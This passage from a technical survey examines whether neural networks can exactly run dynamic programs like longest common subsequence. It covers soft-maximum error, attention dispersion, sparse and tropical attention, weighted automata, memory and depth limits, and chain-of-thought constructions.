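| 10 | 3.0002 | 2.9995 |

At β = 1, log-sum-exp includes contributions from the other 1,682 routes that obscure the single best one. The weighted mean loses most of the information about the number of routes as the computation proceeds.

The number of routes grows exponentially with the length of the strings, so the amount by which log-sum-exp exceeds the true maximum can grow linearly. If two strings of 100 characters have no letter in common, every route scores 0, and the logarithm of the number of routes is about 173. At a sharpness of β = 5, the program returns an LCS length of 34.7, when the true length is 0. An error below one half would require a sharpness of about 350, and the required sharpness would increase in proportion to the length of the strings. The weighted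 mean returns exactly 0 in this case at any sharpness.

The weighted mean does not form a semiring with addition, because its result depends on how the scores are grouped. At β = 1, averaging 3, 2 and 2 together gives 2.58. Merging the two 2s first and then adding the 3 gives 2.73, and merging the 3 with one of the 2s first gives 2.49. The last cell therefore has no formula like the one above, in which each route counts according to its score alone. Its value is still the average score of a random walk that starts at the last cell and moves to each predecessor with a probability equal to its weight, so it never exceeds the best score. But the probability of a route also depends on the values in cells beside it, so two routes with the same score can have different probabilities.

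The loss in each cell adds to the losses before it. A maximum never magnifies the errors in its inputs, so the total loss is at most the loss per cell times the number of steps in the longest route. *Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Boltzmann Softmax Updates* (2019) proves a bound of this kind for value iteration, a dynamic program that computes the best long-run reward from each state. With A possible actions and a discount factor γ, by which each step into the future reduces a reward, the error is at most

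$$\frac{\log A}{\beta\,(1-\gamma)}$$

The factor 1/(1 − γ) is the sum 1 + γ + γ² + …, with one term for each step's loss. The LCS recurrence has no discount, so only the length of the route limits the sum.

The LCS is still an easy case for the weighted mean because its options either tie or differ by a whole unit. At β = 5, when one option leads the other two by one unit, the mean falls 0.013 below the maximum at each step. The best route for ABCDE and FACGD has six such steps, which accounts for the 0.08 shortfall in the table above. For two identical strings of 100 different symbols, the total error would be about 1.3 at β = 5, enough to make the rounded answer wrong, but only 0.009 at β = 10. The sharpness that a gated network needs therefore grows only with the logarithm of the length, provided the accumulated error stays small compared with one unit. With graded similarities between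 words, the options can lie much closer together, so this logarithmic growth is no longer guaranteed.

### Smoothed dynamic programs and soft tracebacks

Some researchers soften a dynamic program on purpose, so that they can train a network through it. Cuturi and Blondel (2017), in *Soft-DTW*, did this for dynamic time warping, which aligns two time series that run at different speeds, such as two recordings of the same word. Its recurrence is

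$$r[i,j] = \delta(x_i, y_j) + \min\big(r[i-1,j-1],\; r[i-1,j],\; r[i,j-1]\big)$$

where δ measures how much two points differ. Cuturi and Blondel replaced the minimum with its log-sum-exp counterpart, −γ log Σ e^(−a/γ). Here γ is 1/β (and no longer a discount). The cost of filling the table still grows as the product of the two lengths.

Gradient descent uses the gradient of the result with respect to the inputs. With a hard minimum, this gradient depends only on the best alignment, and it jumps when a different alignment becomes the best. With a soft minimum, the gradient changes smoothly. Its gradient with respect to the pairwise costs is an average of all alignments, each weighted in proportion to e^(−cost/γ). Cuturi and Blondel compute this average by working backwards through the table. Each cell receives a share from each of its three successors, and the shares are the softmax weights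 from the forward pass.

This amounts to a soft traceback. In the LCS example, the gradient with respect to a match indicator is the total weight of the routes that use that match. At β = 5, matches A, C and D each get about 0.93, where the hard traceback would give 1. At β = 1 they get 0.19, 0.23 and 0.19, so the best route is barely distinguishable from the others.

The excess of log-sum-exp over the maximum also causes a problem in soft-DTW. Aligning a series with itself should give a value of 0. But the perfect alignment contributes 1 to the sum and every other alignment adds something positive, so the result is negative. *Differentiable Divergences Between Time Series* (2020) notes that soft-DTW doesn't reach its minimum when the two series are equal, and corrects this with a modified measure.

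A more general treatment comes from Mensch and Blondel (2018), in *Differentiable Dynamic Programming for Structured Prediction and Attention*. They define a smoothed maximum as

$$\max\nolimits_\Omega(x) = \max_q \Big(\sum_k q_k x_k - \Omega(q)\Big)$$

where q ranges over all sets of non-negative weights that sum to one, and Ω is a penalty on concentrated weights. Without a penalty, all the weight goes to the largest option and the result is the ordinary maximum. If the penalty is −H/β, the best weights are the softmax weights and the result is log-sum-exp, as in the entropy identity. A penalty on the sum of squared weights gives a smoothed maximum whose weights can be exactly zero.

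Replacing the maximum in every cell with such an operator makes the program differentiable, and Mensch and Blondel prove that its gradient is always the average path of a random walk backwards through the graph. They also prove that, with log-sum-exp on a graph with N junctions, the result exceeds the true maximum by at most (N − 1)(log N)/β. This bound is loose for the five-by-five grid, where it is 125/β, compared with 7.4/β from counting the routes.

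Mensch and Blondel also show that smoothing the maximum cell by cell usually gives a different result from smoothing once over all the routes. Among penalties that sum a separate term for each weight, only entropy, which produces log-sum-exp, makes the two results agree.

Match-SRNN's gated cell doesn't belong to Mensch and Blondel's family of operators. Those operators never decrease when an option increases, but the cell's weighted mean, M, can. The cell uses the softmax weights p_k but omits the H/β term, and this also changes the gradient. The derivative of M with respect to option x_k is p_k(1 + β(x_k − M)), which is negative for any option more than 1/β below M. Backpropagating through a gated network therefore doesn't give the proportions in which different paths contribute to its result.

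### Attention over a growing number of positions

A softmax inside a grid cell always compares the same few options, but an attention head compares every position in the input, so a longer input gives it more lower-scoring positions to suppress. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025) prove in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that a head whose scores stay within fixed limits must eventually fail to suppress them as the input grows.

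Suppose all n scores lie between a and b, let δ = b − a be their spread, and let θ = 1/β be the temperature. Then each weight satisfies

$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k/\theta}}{\sum_l e^{s_l/\theta}} \;\le\; \frac{e^{b/\theta}}{n\, e^{a/\theta}} = \frac{1}{n}\, e^{\delta/\theta}$$

because the numerator is at most e^(b/θ) and each of the n terms in the denominator is at least e^(a/θ). The same argument gives a lower bound of e^(−δ/θ)/n. As n grows, every weight shrinks in proportion to 1/n, including the one on the correct position. Veličković and colleagues call this dispersion.

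The assumption of bounded scores holds for many transformers. If the inputs come from a finite vocabulary and every layer is continuous, all internal vectors stay within a bounded region at any sequence length, because attention only averages them. When a sequence contains one large item and enough copies of a smaller one, the large item's weight therefore falls below the computer's numerical precision, and the network's output is the same as if the large item weren't there.

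The theorem has exceptions. *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (2024) shows that soft attention can imitate various kinds of hard attention if its sharpness grows with the input length. Some of the constructions also use position information that grows without bound. The paper lists rounding and certain forms of normalisation as other ways around the earlier impossibility results.

How soon dispersion matters depends on the spread. Veličković and colleagues fed a code file of about 4,000 tokens to two versions of Gemma, Google's open language model. In the 2-billion-parameter version, the spread averaged 5.69 and ranged from 2.28 to 14.78 across heads. A head with spread δ can give the most weight to one position when that position has the top score and all the others have the bottom score. At a temperature of 1, that weight is 1/(1 + (n − 1)e^(−δ)). For the average spread,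 it falls to one half at about 297 positions and to 7% at 4,000. For the smallest spread it reaches one half at only 11 positions, but for the largest it could stay above one half up to 2.6 million. The 7-billion-parameter version had a similar average, 5.82, and one spread as large as 32.74, for which the bound has no practical effect. The lemma therefore severely limits how sharply a typical head can select at ordinary lengths, though some heads can still select sharply.

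Veličković and colleagues tested the effect by training a network with a single attention head to find a maximum. Each item has a random priority between 0 and 1 and belongs to one of ten classes, and the network must name the class of the highest-priority item. Training used sets of 5 to 16 items. Averaged over ten training runs, accuracy was 98.6% with 16 items, 81.3% with 256, 53.8% with 1,024, and 12.4% with 16,384, which is barely better than guessing.

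The lemma doesn't apply to Match-SRNN, which has four gates per cell regardless of string length, so its gate entropy never exceeds log 4. *DashAttention* (2026) applies the same reasoning to attention that keeps only the k highest scores before the softmax, which limits the entropy to log k. Longer strings degrade a grid network's performance by increasing the number of cells along a route. A transformer filling the same table would face both problems, since each head would have to pick out three neighbours among all the positions.

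### Raising the sharpness with length

The simplest remedy for dispersion is to make β grow with n. Scalable softmax, for example, multiplies the scores by log n and a learned constant. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) attributes retrieval failures in contexts of up to a million tokens to dispersion, and tests this scaling along with a shortlist of documents that limits what enters the softmax.

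How fast β has to grow is less settled than it may look. *TabICLv2* (2026), for instance, cites a proof that scaling by log n is necessary to keep attention sharp. But that proof assumes that all the wrong positions trail the right one by the same gap. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, replace this assumption with a count. Let N(t) be the number of positions, including the winner, whose scores lie within t of the highest. The critical sharpness is

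$$\Lambda = \max_{t>0} \frac{\log N(t)}{t}$$

All the weight ends up on the largest score if β grows faster than Λ, but the difference between the two largest weights vanishes if β grows more slowly. When every other score is 1 below the largest, Λ is log n, as in the proof.

Finding the largest of n random priorities between 0 and 1 is much harder. The second largest is typically only about 1/n smaller, so if the scores are proportional to the priorities, the required sharpness Λ is around n log 2, or more than 11,000 for 16,384 items. Multiplying the scores by log n is not enough, because Λ grows in proportion to n.

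Real language models don't follow a single rule for the sharpness β either. Hayase and Karakida varied the exponent ξ in β ∝ (log n)^ξ. For Qwen-7B-Chat, run on texts longer than its training window, the best ξ was between 2 and 2.5. When they trained a small GPT-style model from scratch and let it learn a separate sharpness for each position, a ξ of 0.4 to 0.5 fit the learned values best.

Veličković and colleagues propose an adaptive temperature method that measures the entropy of a head's attention weights and, if it is high, lowers the temperature using a formula they fitted in advance. Without retraining, this raised accuracy on the maximum task from 53.8% to 57.7% at 1,024 items and from 12.4% to 14.0% at 16,384. The improvements are statistically significant but small, and they call the method ad hoc because the lemma still applies at any temperature above zero. Applying the same formula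 to Gemma only after training didn't work well, but fine-tuning the model with the formula in place improved results on nearly all of thirty textbook algorithms.

Veličković and colleagues argue against setting a trained network's temperature to zero, because the highest score sometimes belongs to the wrong item, and selecting only that item discards the right one.

### Weights that are exactly zero

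Softmax gives every position some weight, however low its score. The α-entmax function cuts low scores off:

$$p_k = \big[(\alpha - 1)\,s_k - \tau\big]_+^{1/(\alpha-1)}$$

The brackets replace negative values with zero, and τ is the threshold that makes the weights sum to one. At α = 2, this is the rule that a squared penalty gives in Mensch and Blondel's framework, and as α approaches 1, it becomes softmax. If the largest score exceeds every other score by at least 1/(α − 1), it gets all the weight, no matter how many other scores there are. The required gap is 1 at α = 2, 2 at α = 1.5, and infinite for softmax. For the scores 3, 2 and 2, α = 2 puts all the weight on the 3, so the weighted mean of the scores is exactly 3.

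Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, trained small transformers with entmax on sequences of 64 tokens. They also tested ASEntmax, a version in which each head learns how its sharpness should vary with sequence length. On a recall task, in which the network looks up values by their keys, ASEntmax got 95.3% of sequences right at 1,024 times the training length, compared with 26.7% for scalable softmax, 9.3% for plain entmax and 3.0% for softmax. Entmax's ability to assign weights of exactly zero was not enough on its own, and at 256 times the training length plain entmax did worse than softmax, 66.8% against 80.2%.

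ASEntmax's advantage doesn't extend to every task. In copying sequences at 64 times the training length, scalable softmax scored 95.8% and ASEntmax 86.6%. In sorting, ASEntmax scored 79.7% at four times the training length, where softmax scored zero, but all the methods scored zero at eight times. The sorting result is a better guide to dynamic programming than the recall result, because sorting and dynamic programming both require many selections that all have to be correct.

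### Attention in the max-plus semiring

Alpay and Senturk (2026) prove in *The Geometry of Thought* that softmax attention turns into a max-plus matrix product as the sharpness β goes to infinity. They conclude that a transformer's forward pass effectively executes a Bellman–Ford update, the step in which a path-finding program improves each node's value using its neighbours' values. But the theorem concerns the limit, and a trained head with a spread of 5.69 is far from it. Even at infinite sharpness, an ordinary head returns the value stored at the position with the highest score. Bellman–Ford needs the largest sum of an edge weight and a stored value, so the network's scores would also have to reflect the values it is comparing.

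Hashemi, Teska and colleagues (2025), in *Tropical Attention*, build the max-plus operations into the network. ("Tropical" is the mathematicians' name for max-plus algebra.) Their attention layer first takes the logarithm of the positive part of each input and subtracts a learned offset. It computes queries, keys and values with max-plus products, in which each output is the largest of several sums of an input and a weight. The score of position j for position i depends on the differences between the entries of query and key:

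$$S_{ij} = -\big(\max_d (q_{id} - k_{jd}) - \min_d (q_{id} - k_{jd})\big)$$

For the query (2, 0, 1) and the key (1, 0, 0), the differences are 1, 0 and 1, so the score is −1. Adding the same number to every entry of the query doesn't change the score. The layer then computes max_j (S_ij + v_j) for each entry of the values. With scores of −1 and 0 and values of 7 and 5, the result is max(7 − 1, 5 + 0) = 6. The weights can't disperse because the layer doesn't average. Finally, the layer applies the exponential function to return to ordinary numbers.

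Hashemi and colleagues prove that such a network can run any max-plus dynamic program on a graph without cycles. For N nodes and T steps, they use T layers, each with one head per node. The keys of a node's predecessors are identical to its query, so their scores are 0, while all other positions get scores too low to affect the maximum. The values hold the predecessors' current results plus the edge weights. Each head then returns the largest of these sums, and each layer carries out one step of the program.

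This is a proof by construction, and the networks in the experiments are quite different, with one layer and two heads. Hashemi and colleagues trained them on inputs of length 8, tested them at length 64 (16 for graph problems), and compared them with otherwise identical networks that used ordinary softmax or adaptive temperature. The first two rows below give F₁ scores, which reach 100% when every label is right, and the other rows give mean squared errors.

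| Task and test | Softmax | Adaptive temperature | Tropical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickselect, longer inputs | 3% | 17% | 68% |
| Subset sum, longer inputs | 18% | 30% | 80% |
| Knapsack, longer inputs | 41 | 37 | 24 |
| Floyd–Warshall, longer inputs | 37.57 | 38.09 | 20.08 |
| Floyd–Warshall, larger values | 81.44 | 58.17 | 59.41 |
| Balanced partition, larger values | 34.45 | 5.35 | 5.80 |

(Quickselect finds the k-th smallest number in a list. Knapsack asks for the most valuable set of items within a weight limit, Floyd–Warshall for the shortest paths between all pairs of nodes, and balanced partition for the most even split of a list into two sums.)

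Tropical attention scored highest on all eleven tasks when the inputs were longer. When the inputs had larger values, adaptive temperature slightly beat it on Floyd–Warshall and balanced partition. Tropical attention also scored lowest of the three methods at deciding whether three numbers in a list add up to a target when the values were larger, with 25% against 28% and 30%. After random changes to the input, it scored 25% at finding connected parts of a graph, compared with 31% for adaptive temperature.

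Hashemi and colleagues conclude that their networks learn the underlying structure of the algorithms, partly because the attention patterns stay sharp up to length 1,024. But a layer that takes a maximum produces sharp patterns whatever it has learned. The network also makes large errors on larger graphs and with larger edge weights, where the Floyd–Warshall algorithm makes none, and this is evidence against the conclusion. The network's better results show that the max-plus layer is a better starting point for these tasks, but they don't establish state match or causal match. Outside the training range, the network doesn't achieve even output match.

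A later paper by one of the same researchers, *On the Representational Geometry of Dynamic Programs* (Lim and Yoshida, 2026), identifies a more basic limit. Lim and Yoshida call tropical attention a conspicuous exception to the usual failure on longer inputs, and ask whether a problem's min-plus structure determines how it continues to greater lengths. In their counterexample, the first problem is to find the smallest sum of any subset of three numbers. The second is the same, except that it excludes the subset containing all three. For −1, −1 and −1, the answers are −3 and −2. Removing one number or setting it to zero turns both into the same problem on two numbers, so the shorter versions cannot determine which of the two longer problems is meant. A network that generalises correctly must get the missing information from somewhere else, for example from applying one rule with the same weights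 at every step.

### Separating the causes of failure

A soft maximum can fail when there are more competing items, when their scores are closer, or when the chain of steps is longer, and most experiments change all three at once. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Attention at Absolute Zero*, measures them separately. When softmax networks had to find the highest priority, their learned scores were off by a few thousandths of the priority range. This error rarely matters with 16 items, but with thousands it determines which item is selected, and setting the temperature to zero doesn't help. In networks that repeat the same layer, small errors in the state also build up from one pass to the next. On depth-first search, which explores a graph one branch at a time, these errors eventually made the network name the wrong parent for nodes deep in the search.

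Mohsenvand's layer addresses all three problems. It keeps a state for every pair of items and updates it using each possible third item, as a step of Floyd–Warshall does. For each pair, it counts the third items that meet learned conditions. It keeps only whether one count is larger than another and whether they are equal. On every pass it rebuilds its state from the input and these bits, so rounding errors do not carry over. After training on sets of at most 16 items, it found the highest priority in at least 99.95% of sets of up to 16,384 items in all ten training runs.

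Mohsenvand isolated the effect of the soft maximum by training a version that makes the same comparisons but counts softly. Its accuracy fell to 42% at 4,096 items, but with the same weights and a hard count it was right at least 99.96% of the time. The network had learned the correct comparisons, and the soft count caused the errors. Failure on long inputs is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned the wrong algorithm, unless someone has tested the same weights with an exact maximum.

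Hard decisions also make stronger verification possible, because the layer passes on only bits and a finite table can fully describe its behaviour. Mohsenvand used finite checks on the weights to prove that all 23 layers that had learned to answer questions about ancestors in family trees are correct for trees of any size, which no number of test examples could establish. The proof assumes that the language model supplying the facts reads them correctly.

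The computation in each pass grows with the cube of the number of items, and the method still doesn't learn every dynamic program. A more general version, which keeps some real-valued state, averaged 97.04% on a benchmark of thirty textbook algorithms, slightly above the best earlier result of 96.64%. One of its largest errors is on the optimal binary search tree, a dynamic program that arranges keys to make the average lookup as fast as possible. Mohsenvand attributes this failure to training, because gradient descent does not find the recurrence.

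## Whether the network has enough memory and steps to fill the table

Even if a network can compute the maximum exactly, it can run the LCS program only if it can store the table's cells and has enough steps to compute them. A gated network can implement some much smaller dynamic programs exactly, and these cases show what an exact implementation depends on.

### A gated recurrence that is a dynamic program

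A weighted automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states that reads a string one symbol at a time. Arrows lead from state to state, and each arrow has a weight that depends on the current symbol. The score of a path is the product (⊗) of its weights, and the string's score combines (⊕) the scores of all the paths that read it. The forward algorithm computes this score with a dynamic program whose table has one cell for each pair of state and position in the string.

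Peng, Schwartz and colleagues (2018), in *Rational Recurrences*, show that a simple gated network performs the same computation. Each number in its state follows the rule

$$c_t = f_t\, c_{t-1} + u_t$$

where the gate f_t and the new input u_t depend only on the current symbol. The matching automaton has two states, "start" and "end". It can wait in "start" at a weight of 1. At some symbol it crosses to "end" with weight u_t, and after that it stays there, with weight f_t for each further symbol. Its only choice is where to cross. Suppose a string of three symbols gives u = 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4, with f₂ = 0.5 and f₃ = 0.9:

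| Crosses at symbol | Weight of the path |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.225 |
| 2 | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.4 |

The network's state goes from 0.5 to 0.45 to 0.805, the sum of the three path weights. Replacing the sum with a maximum gives the Viterbi algorithm, and the state then goes from 0.5 to 0.25 to 0.4, the weight of the best path. In logarithms, this becomes the max-plus recurrence c_t = max(f_t + c_{t−1}, u_t).

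*SoPa* (Schwartz, Thomson and Smith, 2018) built a text classifier from larger automata of this kind, each with two to seven states and representing a loose phrase pattern. At every word, an automaton can stay in its current state or move to the next one, and it can also move on without using up a word. One five-state pattern matched "funniest and most likeable book" by staying in place for "most". The network's state is the table, so no probe is needed to find it. The i-th number in that state is the score of the best path that reaches state i of the pattern after the words read so far.

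Networks train less well with the maximum than with the sum, though. On a standard test of predicting English text, Peng and colleagues got a perplexity (lower is better) of 69.2 with the sum and 71.7 with the maximum, in two-layer networks of the same size. They suspect the difference comes from how their max-plus version computes its inputs. The sum version scales each input by 1 − f_t, and max-plus has no such subtraction.

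Several current architectures use the same recurrence. In Mamba, a recurrent alternative to the transformer, and in the recurrent layers of Google's Griffin models, each number in the state follows c_t = f_t c_{t−1} + u_t, with f_t and u_t computed from the input. Both architectures first blend each symbol with the three before it, which makes the equivalent automaton much larger. For an older network that processes K symbols at a time, Peng and colleagues' construction needs on the order of 2|Σ|^(K−1) states, where |Σ| is the number of different symbols. With K = 4, that is about 2,000 states for a ten-letter alphabet and 250 trillion for a vocabulary of 50,000 words. The equivalence also holds for only one layer at a time, because in a stack the second layer's gates depend on the first layer's states, and therefore on the whole string up to that point.

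The equality fails when a gate depends on the state it multiplies. In the example, doubling u₁ doubles the weight of the path that crosses at symbol 1 and doesn't change the weights of the other two. If f₃ depended on c₂, doubling u₁ would also change f₃, which is a factor in the weight of the path that crosses at symbol 2. The result would no longer be a sum of separate path weights.

Peng and colleagues conjectured that LSTMs and GRUs, whose gates depend on the state, have no equivalent automaton. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) describes a later proof that some "saturated" LSTMs, whose gates are fully open or fully closed, have no equivalent automaton. The proof uses a table with a row for every beginning of a string and a column for every ending. An automaton with d states gives a table with at most d independent rows, but the table for one function that a saturated LSTM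 computes has infinitely many. Saturated GRUs can be in only finitely many states, so they have equivalent automata, though these may be enormous.

Match-SRNN's gates must depend on the neighbouring states because they select the largest option, so the network matches the LCS program only approximately. A grid unit that took the maximum directly, as SoPa does, could use weights that depend only on the two characters.

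### Why a fixed-size state is too small

An ordinary recurrent network has no grid. It would read the first string, then the second, and then give the length of their LCS. Suppose two different strings of length n, x and x′, leave the network in the same state. If x then follows as the second string, the network must give the same answer in both cases. But the LCS of x with itself has length n, while the LCS of x′ with x is shorter, because two strings of length n share a subsequence of length n only if they are equal. So the network needs a different state for each of the |Σ|ⁿ possible first strings, which takes at least

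$$n \log_2 |\Sigma| \text{ bits.}$$

Ten 16-bit numbers hold 160 bits, enough for at most 48 letters from the ten-letter alphabet in Wan and colleagues' LCS experiment. The limit depends on the number of bits rather than the number of units, since a single number of unlimited precision could encode a string of any length. It is much less restrictive for large networks, because five million 16-bit numbers could in principle hold 40 million letters of DNA. The argument rules out a fixed-size network that is right at all lengths, but it gives little indication of whether a large network could process strings of a hundred letters.

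Memory proportional to the length n is also enough. The program can keep the first string and update one row of the table for each character of the second. The row takes n bits if it is stored as the differences between neighboring entries, which are each 0 or 1.

The problem remains even if the network reads the two strings side by side, one character from each per step. If we add n copies of # to the end of x and n copies of $ to the beginning of y, the LCS stays the same because neither symbol matches anything in the other string. But the network now reads all of x before it reaches the original characters of y.

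Match-SRNN has enough memory because it keeps a state for every cell. An implementation could save memory by discarding finished rows, but for two strings of 100 letters it would still keep about 100 states. Each cell also receives its two characters directly as input, so the states don't have to store the strings. A transformer stores vectors for every token and can attend to them later, so its memory also grows with the input.

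An algorithm that can reread both strings needs slightly less memory than one that sees each only once. *Longest Common Subsequence in Sublinear Space* (2020) gives a polynomial-time algorithm that uses on the order of n (log n)^1.5 / 2^√(log n) bits. With all hidden constants set to 1, this doesn't fall below n until n is around 2^99.

### How many rounds the table takes

Cells on the same anti-diagonal (those with the same i + j) don't depend on each other, so a parallel machine can fill them at once. A table with m rows and n columns then takes m + n − 1 rounds. The 25 cells for ABCDE and FACGD take nine rounds, and the 10,000 cells for two strings of 100 letters take 199. A transformer that used one layer per round would need 199 layers for the 100-letter strings and would fail on longer ones.

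There is a faster way, but it computes different things along the way. Let B_k(p,q) be the highest score of any route from junction p of the grid to junction q in at most 2^k steps. Then

$$B_{k+1}(p,q) = \max_r \big( B_k(p,r) + B_k(r,q) \big)$$

because a route of up to 2^(k+1) steps has a midpoint r that splits it into two halves. Each round doubles the reach. The longest route through the grid for two 100-letter strings has 200 steps, so eight rounds are enough.

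| Method | Rounds for two 100-letter strings | Values kept |
|---|---|---|
| One cell at a time | 10,000 | Cells of the LCS table |
| Anti-diagonals | 199 | Cells of the LCS table |
| Doubling | 8 | Best scores between pairs of junctions |

Doubling uses about 26.5 million pairs of junctions, but only the pairs that start at the top left corner correspond to cells of the LCS table. The method never computes a cell from its three neighbours. A shallow network that gives correct answers for long strings may be using a similar method instead of filling the table.

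### What the depth theorems say about the LCS

Theorists measure a network's depth by comparing it with circuits, networks of logic gates whose number grows only polynomially with the length of the input. AC⁰ is the class of problems that such circuits can solve at a fixed depth with "and", "or" and "not" gates. TC⁰ adds gates that take a majority vote. NC¹ allows only gates with two inputs, but lets the depth grow with the logarithm of the length, and TC¹ combines majority gates with logarithmic depth. NL contains the problems that a machine can solve with a logarithmic amount of memory if it always guesses correctly. These classes are nested:

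$$AC^0 \subset TC^0 \subseteq NC^1 \subseteq NL \subseteq TC^1$$

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, prove that fixed-depth transformers with idealised hard attention can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰ when the input ends with blank "padding" tokens that serve as workspace. If the network also repeats a block of layers about log n times, where n is the input length, it can solve exactly the problems in TC¹. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) shows that fixed-depth padded transformers reach TC⁰ if their numerical precision grows with the input, but only AC⁰ if it stays constant.

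Computing the length of the LCS is too hard for AC⁰ circuits. The LCS of 10110 and 11111 is 111, and in general the LCS of a binary string and an equally long string of ones has as many characters as the first string has ones. A circuit that computes LCS lengths can therefore be used to check whether most of a string's bits are ones, which AC⁰ circuits provably cannot do. The same argument applies to edit distance, because the distance from a binary string to an equally long string of ones is its number of zeros. So a padded transformer with fixed depth and constant precision can't compute either one correctly for every input length.

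*Asymmetric Streaming Algorithms for Edit Distance and LCS* (2020) notes that both problems are in NL, because a machine that guesses each step of the best route through the table only has to remember its position and the number of matches so far. Finding the LCS length can therefore be reduced to checking whether paths exist in a graph. The graph has a node (i, j, k) for each cell (i, j) and each possible match count k, and a diagonal step on a match raises k by 1. The LCS has length at least k exactly when some path leads from (0, 0, 0) to (m, n, k).

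*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows how a transformer can answer such questions by doubling. One set of tokens records which pairs of junctions a path connects, and the padding tokens record which pairs have a path through a given midpoint. Each round of doubling uses two layers to update both sets. This construction and the fact that NL lies inside TC¹ together imply that padded transformers of logarithmic depth can compute the LCS and edit distance at all lengths. The construction is impractical because it needs too many tokens. For two strings of 100 letters, the graph has 101³ junctions, or about a million. Twenty rounds of doubling cover it, but it needs a padding token for every triple of junctions, or about 10¹⁸ in total.

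These results leave open whether a fixed-depth transformer with growing precision can compute the LCS. The nearest impossibility proofs are about other problems. Feng and colleagues proved one for deciding whether a grammar generates a given string, assuming TC⁰ and NC¹ are different. Allender, Barrington and colleagues show in *Grid Graph Reachability Problems* that finding paths in certain grid graphs is at least as hard as any problem in NC¹. But a hardness proof for general grids doesn't automatically apply to the LCS, because each connection in a general grid can be present or absent independently, while m + n characters determine all mn diagonal steps in the LCS grid.

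### Writing the table out

A transformer can also get more steps by generating text. Each new token becomes input and passes through all the layers, so the number of sequential steps grows with the length of the text. Chain of thought uses this by having a language model write out intermediate steps before its answer.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, prove that a transformer can fill the table for a broad class of dynamic programs by writing one cell at a time, as an index and a value, with each cell placed after the ones it depends on. For each new cell, attention heads retrieve the characters and earlier cells that the recurrence needs, and feed-forward layers compute the value. The depth, width and number of heads don't depend on the length of the input, though the weights may have to be larger for longer inputs. The network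 constructed in the proof rounds each value it writes to the nearest permitted one, so the small errors of soft attention don't add up from cell to cell as they do in Match-SRNN.

The theorem requires a fixed limit on how many characters and earlier cells each new cell can depend on. Edit distance meets this condition, as does the LCS, where each cell depends on two characters and three neighbouring cells. The usual recurrence for the longest increasing subsequence, the longest increasing list that remains after deleting numbers from a sequence, does not meet it, because each cell depends on all earlier positions. Feng and colleagues meet the condition by splitting this step into a chain of two-way comparisons, which gives 5,050 cells for a sequence of 100 numbers.

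They then trained small transformers on a million examples for each task and difficulty level. The edit-distance strings had average lengths of 12, 16 or 20, and the sequences for the longest increasing subsequence had 50, 80 or 100 numbers. *On Expressive Power of Looped Transformers* (2024), which reused the edit-distance procedure on longer strings, reports that the second string was either random or a corrupted copy of the first. Three-layer networks that wrote out their steps were almost always right at every difficulty level. Networks with three to five layers that had to answer directly were much less accurate, mostly scoring below 60% across the study's four tasks, and their accuracy fell as the inputs got longer.

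This is strong evidence of output match at the trained lengths. But the training data contained every intermediate step, so the networks did not discover the recurrence from the answers alone. Feng and colleagues scored only the final answer, and they tested longer inputs only on arithmetic, where networks trained on up to 15 operations still did well on 16 to 18. The failure of the direct networks does not show that the tasks are impossible for them, because the impossibility proof does not cover edit distance or increasing subsequences.

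*GPT is becoming a Turing machine* (2023) prompted GPT to write out the longest common subsequence (LCS) table step by step and reached 93% accuracy on short problems. Showing the model only the instructions and the latest state of the table saved space, but most of the longer problems still exceeded the token limit at the time.

Merrill and Sabharwal's later paper on depth shows that a fixed-depth transformer that writes only about log n tokens stays within TC⁰, whereas repeating its layers log n times lets it reach TC¹. Padding and repeated layers can therefore replace some of the written tokens, and they run much faster because the network processes all positions in parallel.

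Writing out intermediate steps doesn't overcome the memory limit of a recurrent network with a fixed-size state. Everything the network writes after reading the first string depends only on its state at that point and on what comes after, so the memory argument still holds. *Exploring the Limitations of Mamba in COPY and CoT Reasoning* (2024) shows that Mamba can carry out dynamic programs by writing out the steps if its size grows in proportion to the length of the written solution, which gives it enough memory to retrieve earlier results.

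### Shortcuts through many steps

Doubling also works for automata without weights, whose state follows q_t = δ(q_{t−1}, x_t). Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, use the fact that each symbol defines a map from states to states. A network can compose these maps in pairs, then in groups of four, then eight, and so cover T symbols in about log T layers. They call any solution whose depth grows more slowly than T a shortcut. Unlike the letter-counting shortcut for the LCS, this kind can be right on every input.

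If the second string stays fixed, the LCS program is an automaton too. Its state is the current row of the table, written as the differences between neighbouring entries. For FACGD, the row starts as 00000. As the program reads ABCDE, A changes the row to 01000, C changes it to 01100, and D changes it to 01101, while B and E leave it unchanged. The three 1s in the last row give the LCS length of 3. Each letter defines a map on at most 32 patterns. Composing the map for AB with the map for CD and applying the result to 00000 gives the row for ABCD without using the row for ABC.

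A network that worked this way could hold every row of the table in its internal values, so a probe would find all the cells. But overwriting the row for ABC would not change the row for ABCD, so the network would have state match without causal match, even though every part of it contributed to some correct answer. The method is practical only for short strings, because the width in Liu and colleagues' construction grows with the number of states, and a second string of n letters allows up to 2ⁿ patterns.

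Some recurrences allow even shallower solutions. Picture a robot in a corridor that moves left or right and stays put when it hits a wall. Its position follows a rule with a maximum and a minimum at every step:

$$q_t = \min\big(n,\ \max(1,\ q_{t-1} \pm 1)\big)$$

Two layers are enough for any number of steps if the network has an operation for taking maxima. The network finds the last time the robot was at a wall and adds up the moves since then. In trained networks, Liu and colleagues found attention heads that picked out the most recent wall, as this solution requires. They prove that a large class of automata has fixed-depth solutions, but automata that can track every reordering of five objects do not, unless TC⁰ = NC¹.

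Transformers with at most 16 layers got over 99% of states right on each of 19 automata, using sequences of 100 symbols. These figures are for the best of 20 training runs, and training was unstable. On parity, accuracy fell when the proportion of ones changed, as one would expect if the network counts the ones and has memorised which counts are odd. Accuracy also dropped sharply on longer sequences, but it stayed perfect for an LSTM and for transformers that wrote out each state and had attention biased towards recent tokens.

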